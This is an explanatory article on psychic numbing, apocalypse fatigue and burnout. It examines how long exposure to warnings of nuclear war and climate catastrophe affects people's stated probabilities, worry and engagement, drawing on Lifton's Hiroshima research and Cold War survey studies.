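# Psychic numbing, apocalypse fatigue and disengagement after long exposure to warnings of catastrophe

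## What are psychic numbing, apocalypse fatigue and burnout, and how do they differ?

Psychic numbing, apocalypse fatigue and burnout are terms for ways people stop responding to a danger, or to their work on it, after living with it for a long time. Psychic numbing is a loss of feeling. The American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton used the term for people who face mass death or the threat of it, especially from nuclear weapons. Apocalypse fatigue is the weariness or disbelief that some commentators on climate change see in a public that has heard too many catastrophic warnings. Burnout, a term from occupational psychology, is lasting exhaustion, detachment and a sense of ineffectiveness at work.

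All three terms can describe people whether or not they have changed their minds about the danger. An observer can't tell whether someone who no longer reads about nuclear war has decided that it is unlikely, or still thinks it just as likely but has become unable to care.

### Probability, worry and engagement

A person can report at least three things about a possible catastrophe. Stated probability is the chance she gives it when asked, as a number or on a verbal scale. Worry is how much fear or distress she feels about the danger, and how often. Engagement is how much she attends to the danger and acts on it, whether by reading or talking about it, voting, donating, protesting or working on it. Any of the three might change under sustained exposure, meaning repeated contact with warnings or evidence over months or years.

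Imagine Ruth, a volunteer who campaigns against nuclear weapons. In January she puts the chance of a nuclear war in the next thirty years at 30%, rates her worry at 8 out of 10 and spends ten hours a week on the campaign. In December she still says 30%, but her worry has dropped to 3 and she campaigns for only one hour a week. A friend who noticed only that she was campaigning less would guess that she had come to think the danger was exaggerated. If a pollster asked her only for the percentage, her answers would show no change.

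Psychologists who study nuclear fears make much the same distinctions. In *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026) screened 18,505 search results for research since the end of the Cold War and kept 256 articles. They sort people's responses into beliefs (including the perceived likelihood of nuclear war), feelings such as worry, and actions such as writing to a representative or donating to a disarmament group. They add knowledge as a fourth category, since people can understand nuclear policy well or badly whatever they feel about it.

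There is decent evidence that people's judgments of how likely a threat is are separate from how much they fear it. In *When does risk perception predict protection motivation for health threats?* (Ferrer, Klein and colleagues, 2018), 94 people rated 32 health threats, from head lice to a serious heart attack. They rated how likely they were to get each one, how fearful they were of it and how vulnerable they felt. The correlation between likelihood and fear was only 0.29, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

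The participants then imagined they could guarantee never having some of these conditions, and ranked which ones they would most want to rule out. Fear was the strongest predictor of the ranking. Once the researchers controlled for fear and felt vulnerability, likelihood was negatively associated with the ranking, possibly because people who are keen to protect themselves correctly judge their own risk to be lower. However, fear predicted the ranking somewhat better where likelihood was high.

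If catastrophes work the same way, this would explain Ruth's year: she lost her motivation when she stopped worrying, and the 30% alone wasn't enough to keep her there. But the study fits her case only loosely. Ferrer and colleagues compared different threats at one moment and didn't follow any one threat over time. Their participants also feared the severe conditions more while rating them slightly less likely, which by itself lowers the correlation. And participants only ranked wishes, which is quite different from committing ten hours a week.

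*Analysis of the components of cancer risk perception and links with intention*, a British study, found that people's numerical estimates of cancer risk formed a separate factor from their more reflective judgments of it. The reflective and emotional ratings were associated with intentions to change behaviour, but the numerical estimates were not. Nothing the study measured had a robust link with actual change.

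The wording and order of questions also affect answers. In *Question Order Effects in Multidimensional Risk Perception Measurement*, Meier and Song (2025) asked 1,352 American adults about tornadoes, lead contamination, heatwaves or poor air quality, and varied which block of questions came first. One block asked how likely the hazard was to occur and to harm them. Another asked how severe the consequences would be and how worried or afraid they felt. Answers to the likelihood block averaged 3.07 on a five-point scale whichever block came first. Answers to the severity-and-worry block averaged 3.29 when it came first and 2.98 when it followed the likelihood block.

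So thinking for a few minutes about how bad a hazard would be did not raise people's estimates of its likelihood. This gives some support for treating stated probability as a separate measure, though the result may not hold for ten years of exposure. Polls that ask a single broad question are harder to interpret. The average answer to "How risky is it?" was 4.08 when Meier and Song asked it first and 3.74 when they asked it last. A decline in an answer like that could come from a change in any of the judgments that go into it, or from a change in question order.

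### What each term means, and what should change

In *War Begets War* (Lifton, Crawford and Evangelista, 2025), an interview from the year before his death, Lifton defined psychic numbing as "the inability or disinclination to feel". He was talking about traumatised veterans, in whom he saw numbing alternate with anxiety. In another interview, Columbia University's *Dr. Robert Jay Lifton*, he applied the idea to the nuclear threat. He said pure denial is no longer possible because some part of the mind recognises that a nuclear holocaust could happen, and people numb themselves to that recognition. On this account, people worry less but still believe a nuclear holocaust is possible. They could believe that whether they put the chance at 2% or 50%, though, and Lifton's remark does not rule out their estimate shifting from one to the other.

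The same term has a second use, which causes confusion. Arithmetic of Compassion's *Psychic Numbing*, a web page on why people neglect mass suffering, applies it to indifference toward large numbers of victims: one life matters enormously, but the difference between 87 and 88 lives at risk feels like nothing. The psychologist Paul Slovic calls this by a more exact name, psychophysical numbing. It depends on how many people are in danger and doesn't take time to develop, so someone could be numb in this sense on first hearing of a threat to a billion people.

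Apocalypse fatigue is a claim about audiences. Nordhaus and Shellenberger, in *Apocalypse Fatigue*, an essay for the magazine Yale Environment 360 that the news site Common Dreams reprinted in November 2009, argued that ever more dire warnings had led many Americans to doubt climate science. They pointed to a Pew poll in which belief that global warming was happening fell from 71% in April 2008 to 56% in October 2009. That is a claim about belief, and it makes apocalypse fatigue the odd one out among these terms, because here it is the stated probability that should drop. (Whether the world is warming and how likely a climate catastrophe is are different questions, but a person who says no to the first will presumably give a low answer to the second.)

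Nordhaus and Shellenberger also made a different argument in the essay. They wrote that most Americans had not been paying much attention to begin with, and that the share who worried "a great deal" had stayed at only about 35 to 40% over twenty years. People who never followed a subject can hardly be tired of it, so "fatigue" describes this inattention least well. It describes the fall in belief better than the steady level of worry.

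Habituation is the simplest of the mechanisms. *Habituation to pain*, a review of pain research, quotes the standard 2009 definition by Rankin and colleagues, in which a response weakens because the stimulus is repeated, not because the senses or muscles are tired. The response can also recover with time. Someone who no longer flinches at the monthly siren test can still believe that an air raid is possible. Similarly, habituation to warnings of catastrophe should lower worry, and probably attention, but it gives no reason to expect people's estimates of the risk to change. It also requires no motive, whereas Lifton's "disinclination" suggests that people have one. If habituation is the only mechanism involved, a period without warnings should bring back some of the alarm.

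Burnout has the firmest definition of the lot. Maslach and Leiter (2016), in *Understanding the burnout experience*, describe it as a prolonged response to chronic interpersonal stress on the job, with three parts:

- overwhelming exhaustion;
- cynicism and detachment from the job;
- a sense of ineffectiveness and lack of accomplishment.

The Maslach Burnout Inventory, long the standard questionnaire, measures all three, though some rival questionnaires measure exhaustion alone. In early models, overload first exhausts people, then they pull back from the job and grow cynical about it, and finally they come to feel that they are failing at it. The World Health Organization's *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"* (2019) gives nearly the same three dimensions, adds that burnout is not a medical condition, and restricts the word to the workplace. Under that definition, a newspaper reader who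 is sick of climate stories does not have burnout. A paid climate campaigner might, and an unpaid one like Ruth is a borderline case.

What burnout should lower is engagement. Maslach and Leiter report that it goes with absenteeism, the intention to leave and actual departures, and that cynicism is the part that best predicts who goes. They also warn that most of this research takes a single snapshot and relies on what people say about themselves, so it is poor evidence of what causes what. (Burnout researchers use "engagement" for a state of energy and absorption in one's work, which is narrower than attention to a danger and action on it.)

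The definition of burnout doesn't mention the danger that a job is meant to reduce. Its usual causes, such as excessive workload, lack of control and unfair treatment, would wear down an accountant just as well. So a researcher can burn out and quit without changing her estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. But her estimate could go up if she believes that work like hers is needed to prevent disaster and comes to feel that it achieves nothing.

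Despair has no comparable definition. *Coming to terms with climate change* (Niedzwiedz, Olsen and colleagues, 2024), a glossary of climate and mental health, lists it among the emotions that climate change provokes but does not define it. In ordinary speech the word covers two states. In one, a person is convinced that the catastrophe will come and grieves over it, so her stated probability is very high. In the other, she is convinced that nothing she or anyone else does will make a difference. This is a loss of efficacy, the belief that action can reduce the danger, and it can occur as easily when she puts the probability of catastrophe at 30% as at 90%. Either state should lower engagement. The effect on worry is harder to predict, since some despairing people are frantic and others have gone quiet.

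A drop in worry may be good or bad. Niedzwiedz and colleagues note that climate worry is associated with more environmentally friendly behaviour, and that it can turn into anxiety when it becomes persistent and hard to manage. Calming down may help one person stay engaged, but it may be how another starts to disengage, especially if she calms herself by avoiding the subject.

### What long exposure might do

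There are two main rival hypotheses. The first is that sustained exposure lowers the probability people state. When warnings pile up and the disaster doesn't arrive, or some of the warnings turn out to be exaggerated, people discount the whole message. Ruth would then finish the year at perhaps 10%, and her shorter hours would be a sensible response to her new estimate. The second is that exposure lowers only worry and engagement. This fits Ruth as described, who still says 30% but is mostly absent. The difference matters to anyone trying to bring her back. More evidence of danger might persuade her if her estimate had dropped to 10%, but if she still says 30%, she already accepts the evidence, and another alarming report would probably just wear her out further.

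A third possibility, which gets less attention, is that exposure raises the stated probability while engagement falls. People who follow a danger for years may learn more reasons to fear it and also watch governments fail to act. Ruth might end the year with a stated probability of 50% and one hour of engagement a week. Her withdrawal would then come from despair or exhaustion, and an observer who took it for growing confidence would be wrong, because she would think the catastrophe more likely than before.

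All of these could be true of different people at once. If ten campaigners go from 30% to 10% and ten others go from 30% to 50%, the group's average stays at 30%, and the changes would not show up in a survey that reports only averages. The best evidence would therefore come from asking the same people the same questions about all three quantities over several years.

A person's estimate of a risk can fall without fatigue, because some estimates should fall as time passes. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance of a catastrophe within ten years and thinks the risk is equal in every year. If five years pass without a catastrophe, the chance of one in the remaining five is 1 − √0.7, or about 16%. Her estimate for the original deadline has nearly halved, though her view of the yearly risk hasn't changed. If she had been asked about "the next ten years" each time, she would have said 30% on both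 occasions.

### Estimates that nobody can score

This would matter little for most forecasts, because events would show whether the forecaster had grown complacent. For example, it should rain on about three in ten of the days when a weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. Estimates of the risk of human extinction can't be checked this way, because extinction can happen only once and would leave nobody to score the forecasts, while every year of survival is compatible with estimates of both 1% and 40%. Anyone who reads a survey of such estimates therefore has to judge them partly by what may have biased them, possibly including years of exposure to warnings.

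If weariness lowers the probability people give for a catastrophe, then estimates from those who have spent a decade on the subject are too low, and readers should adjust them upward. If those estimates fell because people learned something, they are the better ones, and newcomers should move toward them. A fall in the estimates is consistent with both explanations. If exposure affects only worry and engagement, it doesn't distort the estimates, but nobody should treat the public's silence or an expert's change of career as evidence that the danger is small. If exposure raises the estimates, the most pessimistic veterans may be either the best informed people in the survey or the most demoralised.

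Disengagement can also distort a survey's results without changing anyone's opinion, because people who disengage may stop responding. Suppose 100 people reply in the first year. Half put the risk of catastrophe at 40% and half at 10%, for an average of 25%. By the next survey, half of the 40% group are worn out and don't reply, so the average among the remaining 75 falls to 20%. The field appears more optimistic, although no one has changed their estimate. If the same number had dropped out of the 10% group instead, the average would have risen to 30%.

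## What did Robert Jay Lifton mean by psychic numbing?

Lifton first used the term for people who had lived through the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, and later for nearly everyone who lived under the threat of nuclear war. His evidence is much better for the survivors, who told him how their feelings had shut down. He saw only calm in the general public, and inferred that people had shut something down to achieve it.

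### The Hiroshima interviews

Lifton was in Japan to study young people when he visited Hiroshima in April 1962. There he met Kubo Yoshitoshi, a psychologist already working with survivors. In *Nuclear Minds*, a history of psychological research on the atomic bombings, Zwigenberg (2023) quotes a letter in which Lifton described the meeting. Kubo had told him that survivors seemed reasonably calm, even when talking about bomb tests and the danger of war, but that certain stimuli set off great anxiety and made them imagine themselves back in the disaster. They also constantly feared falling ill and dying from the bomb, so the disaster had no clear end for them. Lifton found the conversation unsatisfying and decided to do his own study.

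Lifton stayed for six months and interviewed 75 survivors, taping most of the conversations. He explained in *Partisan Review* (1970) that he picked about half of them at random from an official list and the other half because they had long been active in atomic bomb problems. He told Kory, in *The Psycho-Historian*, that he used a modified psychoanalytic interview and regarded the resulting book as his "scholarly contribution to antinuclear activism".

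Interviews like these can show what numbing was like for survivors. They are weaker evidence of how it developed, because the survivors were telling a psychiatrist with his own views about the bomb how they had reacted seventeen years earlier. Half of the sample had stayed engaged with the subject for years, so if numbing was as widespread among survivors as Lifton believed, it didn't always end in withdrawal.

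### How protection becomes a lasting condition

In *Death in Life* (1968), the book he wrote from the interviews, Lifton described numbing as developing in steps, beginning when a person meets more death than she can take in. In *Illusions of the Second Nuclear Age* (2001), he summarised what people in Hiroshima faced: a "sea of death" at the moment of the blast, then bleeding and fever from radiation within days or weeks, and leukaemia and other cancers for decades afterwards.

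Her mind then shuts off feeling. Lifton called this psychic closing-off, and the critic Alvarez (1970) quoted his explanation of why it helps. It lets her deny death ("If I feel nothing, then death is not taking place") and protects her from feeling completely helpless. Lifton thought closing-off was drastic but temporary and reversible, a partial loss of the sense of reality that saves a person from losing it altogether.

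The emotional shutdown becomes a problem when it outlasts the emergency. Lifton used "psychic numbing" mainly for this chronic state, in which survivors could go on feeling as if they were dead. Fear of radiation sickness is a plausible reason why it lasted so long in Hiroshima, since people who expect to fall ill at any time are, in a sense, still in an emergency.

Lifton noticed a milder form in himself, which he called selective numbing. His first Hiroshima interviews left him shaken, but within days the same horrors affected him less. In a passage of the book that Paul Goodman reproduced in The New York Review of Books in 1968, Lifton argued that research on death requires some selective numbing, as do surgery and rescue work. Of everything in the Hiroshima study, his reaction comes closest to the experience of someone who hears about a possible catastrophe for years, because he heard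 similar stories repeatedly and felt less, without any reason to believe them less. But simple habituation would explain his reaction just as well.

### From survivors to everyone else

The last chapter of *Death in Life* extended the idea of numbing beyond survivors. Lifton wrote that the people who created, tested and planned to use nuclear weapons kept their attention on technical tasks, and so had no emotional sense of what the weapons do. He called numbing "one of the great problems of our age". In his magazine essay two years later, Lifton (1970) was more careful and left open how far the whole age had become prone to the survivor's numbing.

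By 1982 Lifton was asserting that people numb themselves to the threat of nuclear weapons. In *Beyond psychic numbing*, an article that year for a psychiatric journal, he discussed the lesson of Hiroshima and the illusions behind American preparations for nuclear war, and found some hope in the beginnings of public awareness. He argued the case at length in *Indefensible Weapons*, which he wrote the same year with Richard Falk, a Princeton law professor. Connery (1983), reviewing the book for the Linacre Quarterly, reported Lifton's view that people refuse to face how helpless they feel about nuclear weapons. Lifton also held that they numb themselves more easily because they have no real experience of what the weapons do.

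It is awkward to extend Lifton's idea from Hiroshima survivors to people who never experienced a nuclear attack. The survivors shut down because they had seen too much, whereas an office worker in Ohio in 1982 had seen nothing, which on Lifton's account made numbing easier for her. Perhaps too much experience and too little can both produce numbing, but her case lacks the overwhelming encounter with death that began the process in Hiroshima, and something else has to replace it.

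Lifton's main candidate was the idea of extinction. In *Images of Nuclear War and Human Destruction* (Lifton, 1987), he pointed out that people regularly imagine a world that goes on without them, which is why they write wills and buy life insurance. A world with no people in it is much harder to imagine, and he thought the mind resists the attempt. That may be true, but someone who can't picture extinction has no feeling to shut off, unlike someone who has pictured it and can't bear it.

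He also thought governments encouraged numbness. His example was a panel that the National Security Council and the civil defence administration set up in 1956, partly to judge whether Americans would support policies that risked nuclear war. The panel advised calm local discussion with fewer images of disaster, because it expected people who dwelt on annihilation to want to avoid nuclear war whatever the consequences. The government never did much with the advice, so the episode is evidence of some officials' aims but reveals very little about public feeling. Lifton later said in the Columbia University interview that the numbing would have happened without such efforts.

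Goodman disliked the extension for another reason. He accepted that a surgeon or a rescue team might go numb in an emergency in order to help. But he argued that a researcher chooses detached work because he is already numb, rather than going numb in order to do it. Whether or not that is fair to Lifton, Goodman had noticed that one term was being used for an emergency reaction, a professional habit and the mood of a whole society. There is no obvious reason why all three should have the same cause.

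It's also unclear that sustained exposure to warnings plays much part in the public version. In his 2001 essay, Lifton said Americans had become used to nuclear weapons, as though they were old trees or mountains, which sounds like an effect of time. Yet he thought numbness was deepest in the decade after the Cold War, when the superpowers had stopped threatening each other and people heard less about the danger. He said fear had surfaced in the late 1940s, around 1970 and in the mid-1980s, and warnings were very prominent in the last of these periods. If he was right about the dates, hearing little about the danger numbed people at least as much as hearing about it repeatedly.

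### Knowing about the danger without feeling it

Lifton mostly described numbed people as knowing about the danger. "We know that the weapons are around," he wrote in 2001, but he thought people's minds no longer connected with the danger. In 1987 he wrote that nobody can be without some awareness of the threat, and that people lead a double life, carrying on as normal while holding an image of extinction. He also remarked that numbing can no longer be "pure denial." He thought nuclear strategists could know what the weapons would do and still plan for their use by forming a partly separate "nuclear weapons self" for working hours.

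Lifton made the same argument about climate change. In *The Climate Swerve*, which Truthdig reviewed under the same title, he argued that most of humankind was coming to accept the reality and dangers of a warming planet, but that psychic numbing could still keep people from feeling the appropriate emotions. He also saw a link to his first study. In Scientific American's *Twins of the Apocalypse*, he recalled survivors telling him of a rumour that trees, grass and flowers would never grow in Hiroshima again.

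Several passages, however, suggest that a numbed person might state too low a probability of nuclear war. In 2001 Lifton wrote that the end of the Cold War had "falsely reassured" people, and people who feel reassured usually think the danger is less likely. He added that people live as though the weapons pose no danger. In the Columbia interview he said that the knowledge of a world-ending weapon had moved "outside of awareness". A person can't report what is outside her awareness, so she might sincerely answer 2%, even if Lifton was right that some part of her knew the probability was higher.

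In *Indefensible Weapons*, and again in 1987, Lifton listed seven illusions that people held about nuclear war: that it could stay limited, that knowing what to expect would help them, that evacuation plans would work, that shelters would save them, that they would behave stoically under attack, that someone would rebuild the cities, and that planning such wars was rational. Most of the illusions concern how bad a nuclear war would be and whether people could cope with it, and someone could hold all seven while still putting the chance of war at 50%.

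The texts support the view that numbing makes people worry less and engage less while they keep a basic knowledge of the danger. They don't establish whether it changes how likely people say a catastrophe is. Lifton himself thought the nuclear danger had grown since the Cold War, so he took the public's lack of fear as a symptom of numbing. But a person who thought the danger had shrunk would have had less reason to be afraid and no need to numb herself.

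### Frightening talks and despair workshops

Peter Sandman, a specialist in risk communication, and JoAnn Valenti turned Lifton's idea into advice for campaigners in *Scared stiff* (1986), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They criticized a kind of speech, made famous by the physician Helen Caldicott, that describes what a nuclear warhead would do if it exploded right there. Insiders called it the "bombing run". Jane Wales, who ran Physicians for Social Responsibility, said she knew its time had passed when someone interrupted one evening to say, "We know all that, but what can we do?"

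Sandman and Valenti inferred numbness by ruling out other explanations. They thought that inactive Americans couldn't be apathetic, since polls suggested that most people knew the threat was dire. These people also didn't seem to be paralysed by terror, because they admitted to little fear. That left people who were "actively working at not caring", which used up the energy they would have needed to act. The argument works only if the list of explanations is complete, but the list leaves out someone who knows that the threat is serious and feels little because she sees nothing useful to do about it. That reasonably describes the person who interrupted the speech.

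Some research seemed to count against Sandman and Valenti's argument. A well-known 1953 experiment had found that a frightening lecture was less effective than a mild one at getting ninth graders to brush their teeth, but two reviews from the early 1980s concluded that scarier messages generally change attitudes and behaviour more. Sandman and Valenti replied that these studies tested people who cared little to begin with, on subjects like smoking and seat belts. For ethical reasons, hardly anyone had tried to frighten people who were already very afraid, let alone numb. The closest evidence came from some studies of audiences with high overall anxiety, in which mild messages worked as well as strong ones, and sometimes better.

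From this they made what they openly called a wager that frightening speeches revive committed activists and wake up the apathetic, but push people who are already terrified or numb deeper into that state. This would explain why so many activists swore by Caldicott's speech, since it suited them. The wager is weak evidence that warnings cause numbness, and it depends on most of the audience already being numb.

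They also distinguished a danger's severity from its probability, and guessed that numbness is mainly a response to severity. People may be readier to act on a likely, moderate harm than on an unthinkable one. They noted that campaigns against drunk driving seem to work better when they warn drivers about losing their licence than about losing their life, though they admitted that the evidence was scanty. If they were right, a person could become numb to nuclear war without changing her estimate of how likely it is.

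Their remedy was to talk about anger, love, hope and action. Anger at the people responsible for the arms race turns attention outwards, whereas guilt and depression turn it inwards. Love gives people someone to protect, and many activists said they kept going for the sake of others. Hope includes both a believable picture of a world without nuclear weapons and a belief that one's actions can make a difference. They wrote that the campaign for a nuclear freeze drew in millions of people in 1982 because it offered credible hope, but that by 1985 many of them had lost that hope and some had gone back to doing nothing. They cited a 1983 study by Tyler and McGraw, which found that antinuclear activists thought nuclear war more likely than the general public did and worried about it more, but were also more likely to think that people could prevent it.

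They thought action was the best place to start, because people tend to adjust their feelings and opinions to match what they have already done. Petitioners had noticed that people were more willing to read a leaflet after signing than before. On this view, a good first step is easy, public and likely to achieve something, and organisers should not make newcomers feel that they know or care too little.

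Joanna Macy, an American activist and scholar of Buddhism, also believed that people had repressed their fear and despair about nuclear war, but she thought they needed to express these feelings together. The Interhelp network ran workshops on this model. Sandman and Valenti wrote that the workshops put people in touch with a fear they already had, whereas Caldicott's speech scared them. In Macy's 1983 book *Despair and Personal Power in the Nuclear Age*, Frances Peavey advised organisers who showed frightening films not to stand up afterwards and add more horrifying facts.

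Sandman and Valenti thought the workshops were kinder than shock and probably useful, but only if people got longer-term support. They had practical doubts, because a movement can't put a whole society through half-day workshops. Most of the people who came were already at least slightly active. Even if all of them left with more energy, that would reveal little about the neighbours who never signed up, the numb people whom the theory was meant to explain.

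Lifton was closer to Caldicott on this than his followers were. According to Connery, he argued in *Indefensible Weapons* that people must break through the numbing and try to imagine the real consequences of relying on nuclear weapons, which is roughly what a speaker giving a bombing run asks of an audience. Forty years later, in a 2022 conversation with Carroll for the website Public Seminar, he said that people need enough nuclear fear to make them act but not so much that it overwhelms them.

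### Is there anything underneath the calm?

The psychiatrist Robert Winer had a simpler explanation for inaction. In a 1985 talk that Sandman and Valenti cited, he argued that most people experience the nuclear threat as remote, impersonal and vague. On this view, they are calm because nothing has alarmed them, and they have no buried terror. Sandman and Valenti conceded that this was partly true. When researchers asked people to describe nuclear war, the answers tended to be abstract, and people with more concrete images were more likely to be activists. But Lifton could say that the others had blotted the images out, and activists may also have concrete images because they have heard so many speeches.

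Jerome Frank, another psychiatrist, blamed "simply a feeling of helplessness". Sandman and Valenti quoted him to support their section on hope, but his explanation competes with theirs. If people do nothing because they think nothing will work, hope and easy first steps should help them whether or not they are hiding any terror, so the remedy could succeed even if the theory of numbing were wrong.

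A deeper problem is that almost nothing a person does seems to count against the theory. Fear of nuclear war is taken as a response to the danger, and calm is taken as numbness. Goodman raised an early version of this objection in 1968, saying that critics might object to a psychoanalytic method that catches the patient whether he mentions a thing or leaves it out, though Goodman himself was satisfied that people really are like that. Lifton's later writing gives critics more grounds for this objection. In 1987 he wrote that no particular symptom comes from the nuclear threat alone, and that nothing in a person's life is "completely free of that shadow". In 2022 he said that complacency about nuclear weapons is "never as great as it may appear".

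The best reply draws on Kubo's remark to Lifton in 1962 that survivors were calm until something set them off, and then became very anxious. This kind of numbness can be distinguished from indifference because an indifferent person would not react strongly to a trigger. Researchers could test the public in the same way, by playing a siren or showing photographs of Hiroshima to people who say they never think about nuclear war, and measuring their heart rate and how quickly they look away. If these people reacted no more strongly than they did to equally unpleasant pictures of something else, Lifton would be wrong about them.

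Sandman and Valenti's version can be tested. If people suppress their fear because they feel powerless, giving them something effective to do should make them more willing to admit they are afraid, at least at first. Winer's account gives no reason to expect this.

Lifton's own favourite evidence is less decisive. He pointed out that nuclear fear returns quickly when events provoke it, as it did after Russia's threats over Ukraine, and took this as a sign that the fear had been there all along. But such threats make the danger less remote and probably more likely, so they would frighten even people who had never suppressed anything.

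## Did people who lived with nuclear weapons come to think nuclear war unlikely?

Mostly they didn't. After forty years of living with nuclear weapons, Americans still thought there was a substantial chance of nuclear war in their lifetimes, and their estimates were about as high when they were asked a similar question in 2018. Their expectations of war fell sharply after the Cuban missile crisis and again in the late 1980s, but both times the danger had probably fallen too. Most people reported little day-to-day worry and took almost no action, and there is reason to doubt that the public was ever very worried for long.

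The fullest evidence from the Cold War comes from *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, a review by the social psychologist Susan Fiske (1986) of more than 50 studies going back to 1945. Most of the studies surveyed American adults. Fiske examined beliefs, feelings and actions separately, which makes her review a good test of Lifton's theory.

In a Pittsburgh survey that Fiske and two colleagues published in 1983, people put the chance of nuclear war within their lifetimes at one in three, on average. The psychologists Tyler and McGraw found an average estimate of one in two in Chicago. About half of Americans told Gallup that nuclear war was fairly or very unlikely in the next ten years. In 1954, people had on average put the chance of another world war at 50/50, and the overwhelming majority expected such a war to be nuclear.

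Fiske concluded that people had become somewhat more optimistic since the 1950s. The evidence for this is thin, because the 1954 survey question was about a different event, and the Pittsburgh and Chicago results differ as much as the Pittsburgh and 1954 results do.

The one big change she found was that people grew more pessimistic about surviving a nuclear war. In the 1950s about 40% rated their own chances as poor, and by the early 1980s about 70% did. In the early 1950s, 68% thought the military would protect the country completely or at least prevent heavy damage, but hardly anyone believed this thirty years later. People may simply have learned what hydrogen bombs and missiles could do, but they didn't cope with the threat by imagining a milder war.

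People still worried little about nuclear war. When interviewers asked what emotions came to mind, they mentioned fear, terror and worry, but said they seldom thought about it. Although 77% supported a mutual freeze on nuclear arms, most people wrote no letters, signed no petitions and gave no money.

This looks like Lifton's numbing, but worry may have been low too early for decades of exposure to have worn it down. Fiske mentions that psychologists set out after 1945 to calm the public's fears of the bomb, but that these efforts soon tapered off because ordinary people were less concerned than the researchers had expected.

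People who never signed a petition may also have acted in private on their beliefs about the risk of war. *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* compared twenty OECD countries between 1981 and 1984 and found that people saved less where more of them thought a world war was likely. This is only a correlation across a small number of countries.

### One chance in three

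Fiske combined people's estimates of the chance of nuclear war with their expectation that they would die in it, and inferred that they are "essentially saying" that they have about one chance in three of dying in a nuclear attack.

The calculation multiplies the chance of a war by the chance of dying if it comes. For someone sure to die in a war, the result is one in three using the Pittsburgh average and one in two using the Chicago average. The chance of dying is the weak point, because Gallup had people rate their survival chances in words, and "poor" could mean 5% or 25%.

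Nehnevajsa (1987), in *Some Issues in Emergency Management*, reported on a slightly later telephone survey of 1,595 Americans for the Federal Emergency Management Agency. They expected only about 27% of the population to survive a nuclear war under existing conditions. If they thought their own odds were the same, they would put their chance of dying in such a war at 73%. Their overall risk of dying in a nuclear war would then be 24% using the Pittsburgh estimate of the chance of war and 37% using the Chicago one, so "about one in three" is a fair summary.

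It is still a summary of averages from different groups of people, and multiplying averages can mislead. Suppose half the population thinks war has a 60% chance of happening and a 50% chance of killing them if it does, while the other half puts these chances at 10% and 100%. The averages are 35% and 75%, which multiply to 26%. But the first half's overall risk of dying in a war is 30% by their own estimates and the second half's is 10%, so the true average is 20%. Something like this may have happened, since some of the people who thought war likely also expected to survive it.

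Fiske compared the average American to a friend of hers who had cancer. The friend had a one-in-three chance of dying from it and felt she couldn't change the odds, but she seldom worried and carried on as normal. Some people called her brave and others said she was in denial. Fiske added that most people with such a diagnosis would be far more upset than Americans were about nuclear war.

The comparison makes the public look stranger than it was. A cancer patient usually faces her one-in-three risk within a few years. Someone who expects to live another forty years and sees a one-in-three chance of nuclear war in that time is estimating a risk of about 1% a year. Most people can put a 1% risk out of their minds without special psychological defences, especially if they think they can do nothing about it.

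That was roughly Fiske's explanation. Most people pay little attention to politics of any kind beyond voting, and they didn't believe that ordinary citizens could prevent a nuclear war. If they were right, she argued, staying calm and inactive was not irrational. She also warned her colleagues about false consensus, the tendency to assume that others share one's concerns. A psychologist who is frightened of nuclear war may conclude that everyone else is frightened too and has suppressed the fear.

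She admitted that surveys can't settle the matter. Some therapists had found deep fear of nuclear war in long interviews, but their patients weren't typical, and nobody had done such interviews with a representative sample. Some psychologists went further than Lifton and treated a low estimate of the probability as a symptom of denial. In *The Prospect of Nuclear War*, a thesis on Canadian soldiers and students, Thompson (1992) called that reading controversial, because people who don't bring up nuclear war may just have other things on their minds, such as raising a family.

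### What one frightening film did

On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear war and its aftermath. Politicians, teachers and activists had argued about it for weeks. Researchers ran dozens of studies, which Fiske's review brought together.

The clearest effect was that people thought about nuclear war more after the broadcast and were less likely to say they put it out of their minds. This happened to people who hadn't watched the film as well as to those who had, so the publicity probably mattered more than the film. The effect faded after several weeks.

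People also became more pessimistic about food, shelter, medical care, social order and their own survival in a nuclear war. The results for emotions were uneven. Some people, particularly those with less education, reported more worry, which lasted at least a couple of weeks. Both viewers and non-viewers felt more hopeless. A few people rang antinuclear groups, mainly to ask for information.

After the film, viewers' estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war did not change, nor did their views on arms control or their belief that they could influence the outcome. This result is useful because earlier experiments suggested that imagining an event makes it seem more probable, and a huge audience had just spent an evening imagining nuclear war. The film showed what such a war would be like but gave viewers no new reason to think one was coming, so they may have been right to leave their estimates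 unchanged.

These studies do not show what years of warnings do, because researchers measured reactions to one event for days, weeks or at most months. They also had no unexposed comparison group, since the publicity reached nearly everyone and the audience had already lived with the bomb for 38 years. The temporary rise in attention and worry is evidence against the idea that Americans had become too numb to react at all, but it does not show whether the tenth such film would have had the same effect.

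In *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, Powell (2023) found that expectations of nuclear war in polls had peaked in 1982 and were already declining by the autumn of 1983, when the film appeared and the astronomer Carl Sagan began publicising the theory that smoke from burning cities could freeze the planet. Powell wonders whether the public had reached a saturation point. Warnings from the previous few years may have had that effect, but the film and Sagan's publicity can't have caused a decline that began before them.

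### Activists, survivalists and everyone else

Antinuclear activists told researchers that they thought about nuclear war for several minutes a day, far more than most people, and pictured people screaming, buildings on fire and miles of rubble. If exposure to a danger lowers people's estimates of its likelihood, these activists should give low estimates for nuclear war.

The activists in Tyler and McGraw's study rated nuclear war as more likely than the general public did, and Milburn and Watanabe later found the same. Fiske did not find this in her own Pittsburgh survey, and she considered the question open. Either result is plausible, because thinking often about a war might make it seem more likely, while believing in one's own campaign might make it seem less likely.

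Tyler and McGraw also studied survivalists, who store food, build shelters and plan how to evacuate their families. The three groups differed in their estimates and in other ways.

| | Stated probability | Worry | Can citizens prevent nuclear war? | Can people survive it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activists | Higher than average in two studies, but not in Fiske's own survey | Often higher than average | Yes | No |
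| Survivalists | Fairly high, though one study disagreed | Low | No | Yes |
| Average citizen | One third to one half over a lifetime | Low most of the time | No | No |

The survivalists thought war was likely but weren't worried about it. If they expected to survive in their shelters, they had no fear to suppress. The average citizen had more reason to be afraid than they did, having no shelter, and less reason to act than an activist, having no hope of stopping a war.

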